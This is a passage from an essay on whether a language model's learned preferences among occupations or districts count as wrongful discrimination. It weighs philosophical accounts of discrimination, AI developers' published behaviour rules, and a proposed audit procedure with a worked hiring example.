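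Other accounts of what makes discrimination wrong can more easily count unintended discrimination as wrong. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off, and that a harm counts for more if it falls on someone who is already badly off. Compared with shortlisting 45% of each occupation, the model's preference moves 15 places from aides to developers. Women lose 12 places as aides and gain three as developers, a net loss of nine. Men gain those nine places, so the number of places lost can't show whether the preference is wrong. A lost place probably counts for more when an aide loses it, because aides earn much less than developers. But that is as true of male aides as of female ones, so the account better explains why the preference harms low-paid workers than why it wrongs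 women.

The harm account also struggles to explain why discrimination is wrong when it leaves the victim better off, as when a racist landlord rejects a tenant who then finds a nicer apartment. Benjamin Eidelson's account in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) can explain such cases, because it holds that discrimination is wrong in itself when it fails to respect people's equal worth or their standing as individuals who shape their own lives. Decision makers may still use statistics on this account, but they must give reasonable weight to available evidence of what a person has actually chosen and done.

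A language model has no attitudes toward anyone, so any disrespect has to come from the people who build or use it. An employer shows disrespect if it learns of the gap and ignores it because women lose out, but not if it had no reason to suspect a gap. Eidelson's demand for individual treatment covers more cases. If an aide has spent three years learning to program at night and lists several finished projects, an employer whose model still marks her down fails to treat her as an individual. A male aide with the same projects would have the same complaint.

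Hellman's earlier book, *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), gives the least weight to intention. It argues that discrimination is wrong if it demeans people, which requires both expressing that they are of lesser worth and having enough power or status to put them down. A principal who makes Black students sit on one side of a hall demeans them whatever the reason for the rule, while dividing the students by surname inconveniences them just as much without demeaning them.

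One preference can be worse than another on the harm account but less bad on the demeaning account. A low score inside a screening system may keep an applicant from getting a job yet express very little, because the applicant never sees it. An insulting public ranking of neighborhoods may be demeaning even if nobody loses a job over it. It is debatable whether a chatbot has the standing to demean anyone, since an insult from someone with no power would not be demeaning in Hellman's sense.

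Finally, some writers object to discrimination because it keeps certain groups in an inferior position. The law professor Owen Fiss argued in 1976 that the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection should forbid practices that worsen the position of long-disadvantaged groups. Sophia Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality* (2020), treats subordination as one of several wrongs that discrimination can involve. The subordination objection clearly applies to an accidental preference for developers, which helps keep women in lower-paid work. On this view, a preference for nurses over mechanics is much less troubling, although Title VII protects men as well as women. One employer's shortlist hardly changes the position of women as a group, so the objection applies better to a model used across an industry than to one used by a single company.

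The harm, disrespect and subordination accounts would all tend to imply that an employer acts wrongly if it knows of a large and baseless gap in its hiring, could easily remove it and doesn't care enough to do so. They differ much more about an employer that doesn't know the gap exists.

### What replaces business necessity when a chatbot has no business?

An employer can defend a preference by showing that the job requires it, a defense known as business necessity. A general assistant such as ChatGPT isn't hiring or renting to anyone, so it has no such need of its own. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, describes the assistant as a tool for users and developers and forbids it to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda (OpenAI, 2025). A preference for certain districts that a model picked up in pretraining therefore needs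 some other justification, and the natural one is that it serves the purpose of the person asking.

The user's purpose can't justify every preference, because the people the model compares are usually not its users. A landlord, for example, may want tenants of his own religion. The 2025 Model Spec covers such cases with a fairness rule that neither users nor developers can override. Under this rule, the model should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and show no preference based on "demographic details or protected traits" unless the law or the context requires it. In the Spec's example, two students submit the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem, and the model breaks the rule by giving Mike a 5 and Maria a 4.5. The model may still discuss group differences, and it should look up average SAT scores by ethnicity if a user asks for them.

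The rule does not mention neutral categories that track a group. The instruction to ignore irrelevant details might cover some of them, such as an address in a job application, but there is no test for deciding which details are relevant. Mike and Maria wrote identical proofs, whereas a developer and a home health aide have done different work. *SpecEval* (2025) measures how well models adhere to their developers' published rules, using other models as judges. A judge applying the 2025 fairness rule would catch Maria's lower mark but would have no clear ground for objecting to a lower mark for an aide.

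OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, including a reorganization on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new edition rests on five values, under which a model should serve what people actually intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes considering the circumstances of those affected. These principles could cover unintended preferences more easily than a rule about demographic details, because once an audit has measured a gap between groups, that gap is a foreseeable consequence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*,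 notes that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow them.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new Model Spec similar in philosophy to the old one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. The example of Mike and Maria had the same weakness. He also quotes a more useful passage, which warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants and suggests that the model raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect. If a landlord asked for tenants in "stable" jobs, the model could point out that payment records would be a better guide and that the job requirement might exclude more women.

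The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution lists fairness, justice and equality among the many values Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm. Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against users, even if the business deploying it asks. A rejected tenant is usually not a user, so any protection must come from the constitution's more general concern for third parties.

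The constitution's passage on even-handedness compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people across political and moral divides. Under it, Claude should give balanced information and use neutral wording on contested questions, but need not offer false balance where the evidence is clear. This guidance applies more to a question about the worth of different professions than to a choice between rental applicants, where someone must be turned down.

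OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives another reason for publishing such rules: people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does in order to raise concerns about fairness. The rules only partly help a rejected tenant, who sees neither the landlord's prompt nor the model's scores.

### Three requests

Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot which area of a city is safest to walk in at night. The purpose is legitimate, and the chatbot can use evidence such as recent violent crime, street lighting and how busy the streets are. A lower rating for a more dangerous area is justified even if most of its residents are Hispanic, but only by as much as the area's conditions support. Lowering the rating further sends customers away from local shops. It can also mislead the visitor, because marking down one of two equally dangerous areas makes the other look safer than it is.

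A landlord who asks a model which of two applicants to accept also has a legitimate purpose: finding someone who will pay the rent and look after the apartment. Occupation is some evidence of income, but the application usually states the income, and a record of past payments shows whether the applicant has paid rent reliably. Once the model has both, occupation probably adds little. One applicant will be refused a home, so the stakes are much higher than for the visitor's question, and the case for using the category is weaker.

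If a user asks whether a nurse's or a mechanic's profession is worth more, the answer depends on what "worth" means. A model can report average pay or years of training. If the user means moral or social worth, there is no outcome to check the ranking against, so it can have no predictive support. Under the 2025 Model Spec, the model was supposed to present context on moral questions and generally take no stance. Under the new edition, as Constantin describes it, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Any single answer does little harm, but a habit of ranking mostly female professions lower would be objectionable under the demeaning and subordination accounts.

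A preference among neutral categories can be justified when the question gives a purpose for comparing them. If a health official asked which workers should receive a scarce vaccine first, the model could compare their exposure to infection and their contact with vulnerable patients. It might then put nurses ahead of mechanics, and that preference would be justified even though it favored a mostly female profession.

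### An evaluation procedure

These considerations suggest a procedure for anyone who finds that a model prefers one neutral category to another:

1. **Identify the preference.** Name the decision and the categories, and measure how much the category changes the outcome under the prompt that people actually use.
2. **Calculate the group gap.** Multiply the preference gap by the composition gap in the real pool of applicants or residents, and check separately whether the model treats groups within a category differently.
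3. **Test its relevance.** Write down the purpose of the decision, preferably before looking at the results, and explain how the category bears on it.
4. **Check its predictive support.** Compare the preference with the predictive reference, meaning the weight that the evidence supports once the model has the other facts in the case. Make sure that the outcome used for this comparison isn't itself biased.
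5. **Try the alternatives.** Replace the category with a more direct measure, or drop it, and record what happens to both the quality of the decisions and the group gap.
6. **Weigh the stakes.** Consider what the losers lose, how many of them there are, whether they can try elsewhere, and whether the same model will be waiting for them there.

A preference is unjustified if the category is irrelevant to the decision, if no evidence shows that it predicts the outcome, or if an alternative would serve the purpose as well with a smaller gap between groups. When the gap is negligible, an unjustified preference is a mistake worth correcting but not a case of discrimination. If a preference passes these tests, the remaining gap has to be weighed against what the decision maker would lose by giving the preference up. Decisions with higher stakes should rest on better evidence.

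The model's preference for developers in the shortlisting example may or may not be justified. In both versions below, the model shortlists 60% of the developers and 30% of the aides. The employer has reliable records of how earlier applicants turned out, and a work test that accurately identifies who can do the job. Within each occupation, men and women are equally capable.

| | Scheduling visits for a care agency | Programming |
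|---|---|---|
| Preference for developers | 30 points | 30 points |
| Group gap | 18 points | 18 points |
| Relevance of software experience | None | Direct |
| Developers who would do the job well | 45% | 60% |
| Aides who would do the job well | 45% | 30% |
| Group gap if a work test replaces occupation | 0 points | 18 points |
| Verdict | Unjustified | Justified |

In the scheduling job, the preference gives developers 15 places that would go to aides based on the evidence, and the shortlist has nine fewer women as a result. The employer gains nothing from the preference and could use the test instead. The stakes are high because the applicants want work. The employer should therefore remove the preference, even though nobody intended it. A supporter of anticlassification could agree that the model is bad at its task but would deny that it discriminated against anyone.

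For the programming job, aides who have learned to program are less common than capable developers, and the model's preference matches that difference. The test would leave the group gap unchanged, so the gap is no reason to reject the preference. But the employer still has a strong reason to use the test. If the model knew only applicants' occupations, it would shortlist on average 36 capable developers and nine capable aides, or 45 capable people among 90. The test would find all 90. It would also give each aide the individual consideration that Eidelson asks for. Someone who thinks discrimination is wrong because it entrenches subordination might go further and ask the employer to train promising aides.

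Real evidence will often fall between these two cases. If 50% of developers and 40% of aides would do the job well, the evidence supports a preference of 10 points, which would produce a group gap of six points. The other 12 points of the gap would be unjustified.
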